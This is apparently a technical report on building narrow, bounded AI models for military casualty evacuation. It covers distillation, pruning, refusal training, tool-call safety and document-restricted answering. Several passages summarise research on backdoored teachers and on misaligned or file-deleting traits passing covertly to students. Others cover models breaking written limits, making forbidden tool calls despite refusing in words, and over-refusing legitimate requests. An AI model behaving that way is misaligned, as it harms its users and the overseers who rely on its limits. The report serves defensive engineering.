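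- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a single skill, closing quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2. The proof covers a purpose-built replacement circuit and a declared set of inputs, and a counterexample exists outside that set.

A proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that tools that verify a network as running software reach their limit at about 64 to 512 neurons. Verifiers themselves have bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems.

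Engineers can guarantee that a label-only student with 100 million weights or more will output a label on the list, because they built it to output nothing else. They still have to test whether it chooses the right label.

### How students compare with their teachers

No public defense project appears to have reported a single-task student's scores alongside its teacher's. The closest recent example comes from hospitals, which need to find names, dates and other identifying details in medical notes before sharing them. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 13,000 notes, then trained a student with 184 million weights to assign each token one of a fixed set of labels. They tested the student on 1,381 other notes with human-checked answers.

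Averaged over nine kinds of detail, the student found 81% of the details and the teacher found 90%. The researchers also tested the student on i2b2, an older set of notes from a different source. The table shows the share of each kind of detail that the models found. The teacher's figures are calculated from the published gaps.

| | Teacher, SHIELD notes | Student, SHIELD notes | Student, i2b2 notes |
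|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' names | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| Patients' names | 95% | 88% | 79% |
| Hospitals' names | 88% | 79% | 39% |

The student lost a little on people's names and half its performance on hospitals. The comparison with the teacher uses only SHIELD notes, so it doesn't show whether the teacher would have lost less. An earlier model trained on human-labeled radiology reports found 87% of the hospitals in the i2b2 notes, so those notes weren't impossibly hard. It found none of the other locations, for which it had no training examples.

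A student model for evacuation could fail in the same way if it learned from one brigade's radio traffic and then had to process another's call signs and place names. It would also need stricter scoring. Posada and colleagues counted a detail as found if their student marked at least 80% of its characters, so seven digits of an eight-digit grid reference would pass.

Results can be much better on uniform text. A student model in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) extracted data from heart-scan reports with 99.65% accuracy. It also estimates its confidence, which could help decide when to hand a case to a person. But those reports are carefully written, and very unlike transcripts of shouted radio messages.

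*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) covers a task closer to line 3, assigning urgency levels to children in an emergency department. Its small models learned from nurses' decisions rather than from a teacher model, and fine-tuning substantially improved their accuracy. The evaluation used fairly complete records, but real triage notes are often sparse, so the researchers regard the results as a probable upper bound on accuracy in practice. They also warn that the models may reproduce the nurses' habits.

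### A warning about small models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 136 military planning scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It measures how often their recommendations respect the law of war when a scenario gives them a chance to break it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best large model, scored 92.0%. Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, scored 38.5%, and two other small models did worse.

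This is a good reason not to put a small general assistant in charge of planning, but it doesn't show that size caused the difference. Nobody had trained the small models for the task, and they differed from the large ones in training as well as size. The scoring is also open to question because two of the three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also the two top scorers.

The compression tests are more informative because they compare each small model with itself at different levels of precision. Storing a model's weights with fewer bits saves memory, but Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 38.5% at 16 bits to 27.0% at 8 bits and 14.5% at 4 bits. A task-trained student might lose much less, but a team planning to compress its student for a field device should run the acceptance test on the compressed version.

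### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Instead of training a small student model, engineers can prune the large one, removing the parts the task doesn't need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark compared the two approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). For pruning, they estimated how much removing each part would change the loss on the wanted task, removed the parts that mattered least, and briefly retrained the rest on that task.

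They first tried to make a small network that recognizes only even handwritten digits. At a required accuracy of 97%, pruning needed less data than distillation to produce a network of the same size, and it could produce smaller networks. Pruning also did better at predicting Python code, where they compared a pruned Llama-3.2-1B with student models distilled from Llama-3.1-8B.

The Python comparison gave pruning an advantage, because the students started from random weights while the pruned model kept much of what Llama had learned. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-training the student substantially improved distillation. A team that starts with a trained small model might therefore get a different result.

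Pruning makes a model smaller, but it doesn't reliably remove unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues studied this in small networks that had learned two skills, both of which involved telling whether certain groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They pruned a network as far as they could while preserving the first skill, then retrained it on that skill alone. Often, some of the second skill came back too. The same neurons contributed to both skills, so keeping the neurons for one preserved part of the other.

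They found something similar in Llama. After retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores. If Llama has a separate set of Python neurons, they couldn't find it with this scoring method.

A possible remedy is to continue training on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero. In the small network examined most closely, this removed the second skill so thoroughly that retraining didn't bring it back. The digit and Python models were not tested outside their narrow tasks, so it is unclear whether the method would remove unwanted skills from a useful language model.

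The same experiments suggest why starting with a general model can help. Of 40 networks trained on four simple skills alongside a harder one that combined them, 27 learned the harder skill, compared with none of 40 trained on the harder skill alone, even with the same total number of examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and many real tasks don't need such broad training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

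A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that have nothing to do with the task. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used essentially the same procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
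3. Fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal. It sometimes says cats much more often than before.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this with a harmful trait. They used misaligned teacher models to generate number sequences and picked the 10,000 most likely to affect each student model. The table shows how often the students then gave misaligned answers.

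| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

The trait passed strongly from Qwen to Qwen and to some extent from Gemma to Gemma, but hardly at all between different models. Liu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the preference gap. In simplified form, for a prompt $p$ and response $r$, it is

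$$G = \log P(r \mid \text{biased instruction}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instruction}, p)$$

Responses written under the biased instruction have a positive gap on average, even if they contain only numbers. When the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training on those responses tends to push it toward the bias. Each example has a tiny, unreliable effect, but the effects of thousands add up. The same numbers don't produce a sustained push toward the bias in a different model.

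Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained with low-rank updates, not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same background instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. However, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a trait passed to a student trained only on random noise, and attributes this to shared starting weights.

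The dependence on prompts isn't very reassuring for a bounded task, because a unit would probably use the same instructions in training and in the field. Nief and colleagues usually saw the strongest effect when the two matched.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether distillation can pass on a tendency to delete files and accounts. They trained a teacher to delete them, had it write plans for harmless tasks, discarded any plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. In simulated tasks where the student's actions took effect on simulated files, 33.9% of its runs irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. An AI auditor found only one more suspicious plan among 1,200, and removing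 it didn't reduce the effect. Results varied a lot between training runs, and all the runs used low-rank updates.

### Vetting the teacher

Developers therefore can't clear the teacher's outputs as training data just by reading them. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on ambiguous situations, where a hidden preference can affect the choice. For the evacuation student, these would include reports like "quiet since" and casualties whose precedence is open to interpretation.

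A team should also find out which base models the teacher and student came from. Using unrelated models seems to reduce the risk considerably but may not eliminate it. Dang and colleagues found a 9.3-point increase in destructive choices when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, but this is weak evidence, because a teacher trained on random harmless tasks caused a 15.2-point increase in a Llama student. Unrelated models may also have different vocabularies, which makes it harder for the student to copy the teacher's probabilities.

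The form of distillation can also affect how much of a teacher's hidden behavior a student learns. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Students learned the rule weakly from the teachers' written answers and substantially more from their probabilities. If a team doesn't fully trust the teacher, it may be worth giving up some of the information in the probabilities.

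Ordinary safety tests could miss a backdoor. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student model that learned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, while becoming better at refusing those without it. The attack required both a compromised teacher model and training prompts containing the trigger. A unit can make this attack harder by collecting its own casualty reports for training instead of accepting a supplier's prompts.

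Defenses against subliminal learning are still at an early stage. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that limits how far the student moves toward a given trait, which cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. This method requires knowing the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to find unknown traits by fine-tuning the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and examining how its weights change.

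A student that outputs only labels limits the damage a trait can do, because the trait can affect only which label it chooses. The student can't give an operator dangerous advice or delete a file. It could still choose N too often in borderline cases, so testers should compare its choices on those cases with the medics' answer key as well as the teacher's choices.

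## Training a model to decline requests outside its task

Training on casualty reports alone does not teach a student model when to use its "out of scope" label, or teach a model that writes free text to decline requests outside its task.

A general-purpose model tends to attempt any request because its developer trained it to respond helpfully on almost any subject. Fine-tuning on casualty reports also makes it tend to start filling in the form after any input, because no example shows another kind of response. This is why the evacuation model might answer a question about ammunition with an invented number, which the original training favors, or an invented casualty, which the fine-tuning favors.

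### Five ways to set the boundary

Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM made the first broad comparison of methods for getting a model to decline requests outside its task, in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). They gave open models with 7 or 8 billion weights some kinds of task to accept and others to refuse, usually with 2,048 examples of each. They then tested the models on new requests of the same kinds, and on kinds that were not in the training data.

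The easiest method is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every message. It doesn't change the model's weights, so even a unit with only a chat window can do something similar. Yunis and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to answer only requests about a named task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. They kept this prompt in place for all the other methods too.

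Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to refuse by pairing in-scope prompts with correct answers and every out-of-scope prompt with the same short refusal. Preference training uses the same prompts and the DPO loss described earlier, but gives each prompt two responses, a real answer and the refusal. The answer is marked as better for in-scope prompts, and the refusal for out-of-scope ones.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's lists over the tokens, joined the averages from all the layers and trained a two-layer network to label the result "accept" or "reject". If the probe rejects a prompt, the software can return a refusal without having the model generate any text. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals,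 which a commercial chat service doesn't offer.

Circuit breakers, which other researchers developed for dangerous requests, change the weights so that the model can no longer process an out-of-scope request normally. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity on prompt $x$ before training and $h'(x)$ is the activity afterwards, the two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{accept}} = \lVert h(x) - h'(x) \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{reject}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x), h'(x))\bigr)$$

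The accept loss keeps activity on in-scope prompts close to what it was. The reject loss reaches zero when activity on an out-of-scope prompt is at right angles to its old direction or points away from it. The output is then often incoherent. One model, asked for a letter to its younger self, produced "words words TV" and kept repeating "TV". The software therefore has to recognize such gibberish and replace it with a refusal.

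### What each method costs on 1,000 requests

In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues had a Mistral model accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing, and refuse mathematics problems and program execution. They also tested it on out-of-scope requests unlike any refusal in the training data, which were general questions and everyday requests such as recipes. The table applies the results to 1,000 requests, of which 950 are in scope and 50 are of this unfamiliar kind. The task score, from 0 to 1, roughly measures how well the model did the accepted tasks.

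| Method | In-scope requests wrongly declined | Unfamiliar requests refused | Good requests lost, of 950 | Bad requests answered, of 50 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 95 | 29 | 0.25 |
| Supervised refusals | 1% | 28% | about 10 | 36 | 0.46 |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | about 10 | 23 | 0.21 |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | about 180 | 4 or 5 | not given |
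| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 95 | 10 or 11 | 0.25 |
| Supervised refusals, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | about 67 | 23 | 0.46 |

Supervised refusal training worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of request than the system prompt alone. But the trained model refused 95% of new mathematics and programming requests, because its training data included similar ones. A team that tested only the kinds of request in its training data would report a 95% refusal rate but might find a rate of 28% in the field. The test set therefore needs kinds of out-of-scope request that the team never used in development.

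Preference training wrongly declined as few requests within the task as supervised refusal training did, and it answered fewer requests outside the task. However, its task score, shown in the last column, was less than half as high, which is a large loss of capability for a model meant to do that task.

The probe answers about 31.5 fewer bad requests than supervised refusals but loses about 171 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if answering a bad request does more than about 5.4 times (171/31.5) as much harm as losing a good one. For the evacuation model, supervised refusals seem the better starting point, because the operator would probably notice a form for casualties nobody reported. The probe might be worth the extra lost requests if software sent the requests automatically.

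That caution also affects the people who receive the declined requests. The probe would send them about 226 of the 1,000 requests, and four out of five would be ordinary. Operators who see this every day may stop treating a refusal as a sign that something is unusual.

### More varied refusals

Yunis and colleagues also reversed the experiment, so that the model had to accept mathematics and programming and refuse the six kinds of language task. The unfamiliar requests stayed the same. With supervised refusals, the model declined no in-scope requests and refused 52% of the unfamiliar ones. With the probe, it wrongly declined 4% of in-scope requests and refused 93% of the unfamiliar ones. On the same 1,000 requests, the model would wrongly decline none and answer 24 unfamiliar ones with supervised refusals, while with the probe it would wrongly decline 38 and answer 3 or 4 unfamiliar ones.

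Some of this improvement may come from the accepted tasks, which changed along with the refusals. But the researchers also varied the number of kinds of request to refuse while holding the total number of examples fixed, and supervised refusals again became much stronger with more kinds. Circuit breakers did better with only a few. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked fairly well with as few as 128. The evacuation model would probably learn more from 20 examples each of 50 kinds of out-of-scope message than from 1,000 questions about ammunition.

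The most useful examples are probably near misses, which resemble the task but fall outside it. When the researchers limited a model to a single task, such as summarizing news, models trained with any of the methods could refuse other kinds of summary if the training data included examples of them. Without those examples, supervised training on refusals worked poorly. For the evacuation model, near misses include MIST reports, resupply requests, changes to earlier requests and messages about casualties at two sites. They contain the same kinds of call signs, grid references and medical words as the messages the model should accept.

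Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with supervised refusals and a probe, unless varied refusal examples are hard to get. They found circuit breakers difficult to tune because small changes in training length caused large swings in performance. Probes worked poorly on their smallest models, which is a drawback if the model has to run on a laptop.

More recent work shows that a strong refusal method can easily make a model refuse requests within its task too. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They found the direction in which a model's internal activity moves when it refuses, and pushed the activity that way while the model ran. This made the model refuse 95% of out-of-scope questions, but also 97% of in-scope ones. They then trained a gate to leave the activity unchanged on in-scope questions, which cut refusals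 of those questions to 0.5% without reducing refusals of out-of-scope ones. The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the method might do less well on unfamiliar requests.

Such wrongful refusals are called over-refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, defines it as refusing a legitimate, safe action without valid justification, and counts a refusal as justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard calls for it. An evacuation model can over-refuse for two unrelated reasons. Its own refusal examples may have made it too cautious about unusual messages, or the developer's original safety training may make it refuse messages with words like "shot in the belly". The earlier tests of gpt-oss-20b showed that a general model can refuse nearly all of a set of legitimate military questions. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes XSTest, an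 established test made of safe prompts that look sensitive because of their wording. Testers could write a military version with graphic but ordinary casualty reports to help tell the two causes apart.

### Off-topic requests in disguise

People sometimes word an off-topic request so that it looks like part of the job, either to get around a restriction or because they are in the middle of the job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 20 open models recognize such requests. Detailed system prompts gave the models 21 roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and listed allowed and forbidden subjects. In English, each role received 50 in-scope questions, 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and versions of those exam questions rewritten to resemble requests within the role.

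Across the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, models missed an average of about 30% of plain off-topic requests and 74% of disguised ones. The paper's headline gives these rates as 12% and 71%, but both figures come from three large models, not all 20, and 71 is the increase in percentage points from plain to disguised requests. Those three models missed about 83% of the disguised requests.

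To score a model, Lei and colleagues combine the share of in-scope questions it accepts, $A$, with the share of off-topic requests it refuses, $R$, in a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

$R$ is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised requests. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 98.38% of plain and 63.35% of disguised requests, which gives $R = 80.87$ and $S = 89.0$. A model that accepted everything or refused everything would have an $S$ of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

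The score is useful for comparing models, but it is misleading when choosing a method because it ignores how often off-topic requests occur. Using the earlier figures for unfamiliar requests, supervised refusals would score 44 and the probe 86. But if only 50 in 1,000 requests are off-topic, supervised refusals make about 46 mistakes in total and the probe about 185. A team should calculate the number of each kind of mistake separately, using the mix of requests it expects.

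Some leading commercial models of 2025 did far better than the open ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both plain and disguised off-topic requests while accepting 99.8% of in-scope questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as well. These results came from system prompts alone, so a strong model may not need refusal training for ordinary off-topic questions. A determined user may still get around the boundary, since Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic requests by rewriting the requests further.

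A model that answers one off-topic request may also become more likely to answer others. In a follow-up test of a single role, Llama-3.3-70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic requests at the start of a conversation but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral's 24-billion-weight model still refused 99%. An evacuation system can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for every radio message.

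A reminder placed after each request, telling the model to go back to its system prompt, raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 54 to 95. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decline 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%. Adding the reminder takes very little effort, but the team has to measure again how often its own model answers out-of-scope requests and how often it declines in-scope ones.

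### Newer models and mixed requests

Nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval scores for models released in 2026. The nearest results are for company chatbots. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of 30 invented companies and asked questions that involved several rules at once. Error rates ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models were also tested on questions that involved only one rule, and made errors 2% to 4% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample.

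Combined rules matter here because radio messages often mix subjects. A medic might report two casualties and request more ammunition in one message. Declining the whole message would delay the evacuation, but handling all of it would take the model outside its scope. Liu and colleagues found that chatbots often got only one side right, either withholding something they should have provided or providing something they should have withheld. The written boundary should therefore cover mixed messages explicitly. A sensible rule is to draft the evacuation request and pass the rest to the operator word for word, with training examples that show this.

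Pressure to finish a task can also lead a model to break its limits. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cybersecurity tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written limit. The models kept to the limit in 34% to 87% of runs. These tests are close to a worst case, since most real tasks have a permitted way to finish.

### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

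Many models can now call tools by writing structured instructions that other software carries out, for example to search a database or send a message. A model that has learned to refuse a request in chat may still make tool calls to carry it out.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compared model responses to matching versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat, one gave the model tools, and one gave it tools and pressed it to comply. Ordinary code checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or bypassing an approval. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

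| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call anyway | Unsafe tool call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how often it makes unsafe tool calls. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often. Command R7B's low rate of unsafe calls is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

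Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped some models much more than others. The rate fell from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

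These were open models, most of them fairly small, and the requests were harmful rather than merely off-topic. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The percentages therefore can't predict how an evacuation model would behave. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found a similar gap in six larger models, which sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange. Software that blocked the calls reduced leaks of private data but did not noticeably reduce how often the models attempted the calls.

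A team should therefore judge refusals by what the model does. If an evacuation model can look up call signs or open a new request, testers should send it out-of-scope messages and count the tool calls it makes, even when its text declines the request. Tools the task doesn't need are best left out. Under the example boundary, only the operator may send a request, so the model shouldn't have a tool for sending one.

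### When the report lacks a fact

A message can be in scope but leave out information the form needs. The model should then abstain on the line for that information and complete the others. Refusal training doesn't teach this, because its examples treat each message as a whole. The output format also has to allow a value such as "unknown".

One way to make training examples is to delete a single fact from a complete report. In the report from Dagger Two, deleting "Will pop green smoke" should change line 7 from C to "not stated" and leave every other line unchanged. Training on both versions ties the changed answer to the missing words. The pair can also be used for preference training, with C as the worse answer to the shortened report. A medic should check the results, because another part of the report sometimes supplies the deleted fact.

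If 60% of the training reports omit the marking but only 10% of real ones do, the model may learn to write "not stated" too often. Artificial gaps are also tidier than real ones, where a speaker may trail off or static may cover half a grid reference, so some examples should come from real recordings.

For each line, testers need to measure how often the model fills in a value the speaker never gave and how often it writes "not stated" when the speaker did give one. Overall accuracy can hide both errors. If 70% of reports don't mention special equipment, a model that always writes "not stated" in line 4 will be right 70% of the time and will miss every request for a hoist.

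Sometimes the speaker gives evidence but the model's probabilities are spread over several codes. The software can then leave the line to the operator when the most likely code falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong code costs $W$ and a question to the operator costs $C$. If the code has probability $p$ of being right, entering it is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)W < C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C}{W}$$

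If a wrong code is 20 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 95%. In the earlier example, N had a probability of 64% for line 6, so the operator would get the question. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that codes given a probability of about 95% are right about 95% of the time. Fine-tuning can make the calibration worse, so testers have to check it on new reports. They may also want a higher threshold for N than for X, because a wrong N is more dangerous.

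There is little direct evidence on how well current models ask for missing facts, but the company chatbots had trouble with a related task. When a rule required them to get something from the user before answering, GPT-5.5 failed 18% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 36%. Liu and colleagues found that models often answered before the user had met the condition. In an evacuation request, the equivalent mistake would be filling in a precedence before anyone had asked the medic for it.

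### What a hand-over should contain

Suppose Dagger Two calls again: "Scratch the smoke, we're marking with panels." Changes to earlier requests are out of scope, so the model should decline to draft anything. But if the operator sees only "I cannot answer that", the helicopter crew will keep looking for green smoke. A hand-over has to give the operator enough to act on immediately:

| Part of the hand-over | Example |
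|---|---|
| Status | No new draft; nothing sent |
| Reason | Change to an earlier request |
| Source | Dagger Two, 38.65, received at 14:32 |
| Original message | Full transcript, with a link to the recording |
| Related request | Drafted at 14:05; line 7 says C, smoke |
| Next step | Confirm the change by radio and tell the coordination center |

Ordinary code can assemble nearly all of this. It can copy the transcript and the time, find earlier requests with the same call sign, and attach a standard next step to each reason. The model only has to choose the reason from a short list. If it chooses wrongly, the operator still has the original words, which would be lost if the model replaced them with its own summary.

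The code should also stop the model as soon as it selects a reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests, rules that required a chatbot to send the user elsewhere produced error rates of 17% to 53%. One recurring mistake was carrying on with the ordinary answer.

When a draft has gaps, the most helpful addition is a question the operator can read out over the radio. An operator can act on "What precedence is the man with the broken wrist?" more quickly than on "line 3 incomplete". Urgent hand-overs also shouldn't wait behind routine ones. A change to an active request could go to the top of the operator's screen and sound an alarm if nobody opens it within a minute.

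## Restricting answers to vetted doctrine and intelligence documents

An operator who receives a hand-over may need to look up, for example, how long a casualty with "priority" precedence can wait for evacuation. A general-purpose model will answer from its weights, and nobody can tell which web page or old manual the answer came from. Retrieval gives the model passages from vetted documents to answer from and cite.

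The evacuation form hardly needs document search, because its only reference document is the list of codes, which is short enough to include in every prompt. Search becomes necessary when the reference material is too large for the prompt. The US Air Force, for example, has to comply with more than 11,400 regulatory publications, according to *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance* (2025). Answering operators' questions about evacuation procedure would be a separate bounded task, with its own written boundary.

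### From approved document to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, an authority approves each document, and someone records its issuing body, date, version, classification and the document it replaces. Software can later use these entries to filter out outdated manuals, which often can't be identified from their text alone, and to filter by the other recorded details.

Software then splits the documents into passages. Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*, did this with 415 public reports on armed conflict, sanctions and other security subjects. Their software followed each report's sections and produced 55,353 passages, averaging 1,138 characters. Each passage kept its section title, page number and links to the passages before and after it.

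Carelessly splitting a document into passages can change what it appears to mean. If the Joint Trauma System's 24-hour limit for "priority" patients on fixed-wing flights is separated from the caution that helicopters have a shorter limit, the model could cite the figure accurately and still mislead an operator waiting for a helicopter.

Most systems combine two kinds of search. Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at names and form numbers, but it can miss a passage about "casualties" when the question mentions "patients". In vector search, a neural network called an embedding model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, $e_q$ and $e_d$, and the software compares their directions:

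$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_d \rVert}$$

Passages similar in meaning to the question usually score high even if they share no words with it. But the old and new versions of a paragraph usually score almost the same.

To merge the two lists, Solopova and colleagues used each passage's rank in both:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vector}}(d)}$$

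A passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). The model received the eight highest-scoring passages.

Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares the best passages from a search more carefully and reorders them. Park and colleagues used one when they prepared the training answers for SALUTE. They took 20 passages from each search, kept the six with the best combined scores, and reranked those to choose three.

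Larger embedding models don't necessarily search better. Among the 15 search systems that Solopova and colleagues compared, plain keyword search and a vector model with 568 million weights did about as well as a model with 8 billion, and all three scored higher than the commercial services. Keyword search had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to build the answer key. But security reports and military writing are both full of distinctive names, so a unit should probably try keyword search before paying for anything larger.

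Finding one useful passage is easier than finding all of them. Keyword search put at least one of the passages cited in the reference answer among its top ten results for 93% to 96% of questions. But on average it found only 78% of the cited passages for questions about risk, compared with 89% for factual questions. A missed passage might contain an exception to a rule stated in the passages that were found.

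Finally, the model receives the question and the labeled passages, with instructions to answer only from the passages, cite a label after each claim and return a fixed phrase if the passages are insufficient.

### Checking that the passage supports the claim

Ordinary code can confirm that a cited passage exists and that the model received it, but not that the passage supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, one AI judge estimated that 15.9% of the citations to real papers didn't support the claim, and another estimated 10.6%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking legal citations remains difficult even when the checker has the right source, because a passage on the same topic may not support the claim.

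An automated check usually splits the answer into single claims and gives a second model each claim with its cited passage. *GANDR* (2026) compared such a checker with two people on 148 claims from legal answers. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that the people questioned, and the people had questioned 80% of the claims it flagged. But its exact verdict, such as "partly supported" or "miscited", matched theirs only 46% of the time. The checker therefore seems more useful for choosing which claims a person should read than for explaining what is wrong with them.

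Its catch rate may also be lower on real mistakes than on test ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that its developers had set to catch 90% of wrong citations in a test where the wrong citations were unrelated passages from the same papers. It caught 37% of the wrong citations in a harder set of examples that people had labeled.

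Different checkers can give very different results for the same answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two checkers on 2,000 claims. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, with 8.7% found unsupported by both. A supplier's figure for unsupported claims means little unless the supplier names the checker and people have labeled a sample from the buyer's own documents.

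### The model can still answer from its weights

A model restricted to vetted documents can still draw on everything it learned from the internet, because retrieved passages are added to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Telling the model to use only the passages makes other answers less likely but can't rule them out. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the result as a competition between the score an answer gets without the passages and the score it gets with them, and calls the outcome "coherence-driven, not truth-driven".

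*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It defines passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, largely from what they had learned in training, though some answers were lucky guesses. Adding documents also made the models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents, but on only 18.6% when it had some.

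An assistant restricted to vetted documents breaks that restriction when it answers from memory, even if the answer is correct, because nobody approved the source. An assistant that does this will also answer confidently from manuals the Army has withdrawn.

Later tests give conflicting results on how well instructions prevent this. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) told a small Llama model to answer only from the passages, then gave it passages on unrelated subjects. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the same questions right without any documents. With properly retrieved passages, the restricted model got only 77.6% right, mostly because it abstained when the search missed the relevant text. The test used just 37 different questions.

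Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, also got good results from small models. With an explicit instruction to abstain, three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights answered at most 3% of questions when the passages were on the right subject but lacked the answer.

Larger models did much worse on *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real business queries. The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined only 42.7% of the questions that could not be answered from the passages, and one Qwen model declined 6.6%. Prompts with an explicit rule about missing information significantly increased refusals in only two models. The *EnterpriseRAG* prompts also contained many other requirements, about tone, format and citations, whereas Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" every time. This may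 explain much of the difference, and it suggests keeping the assistant's instructions short and making that field compulsory. None of these tests included a leading model from late 2026, so a team has to test its own model.

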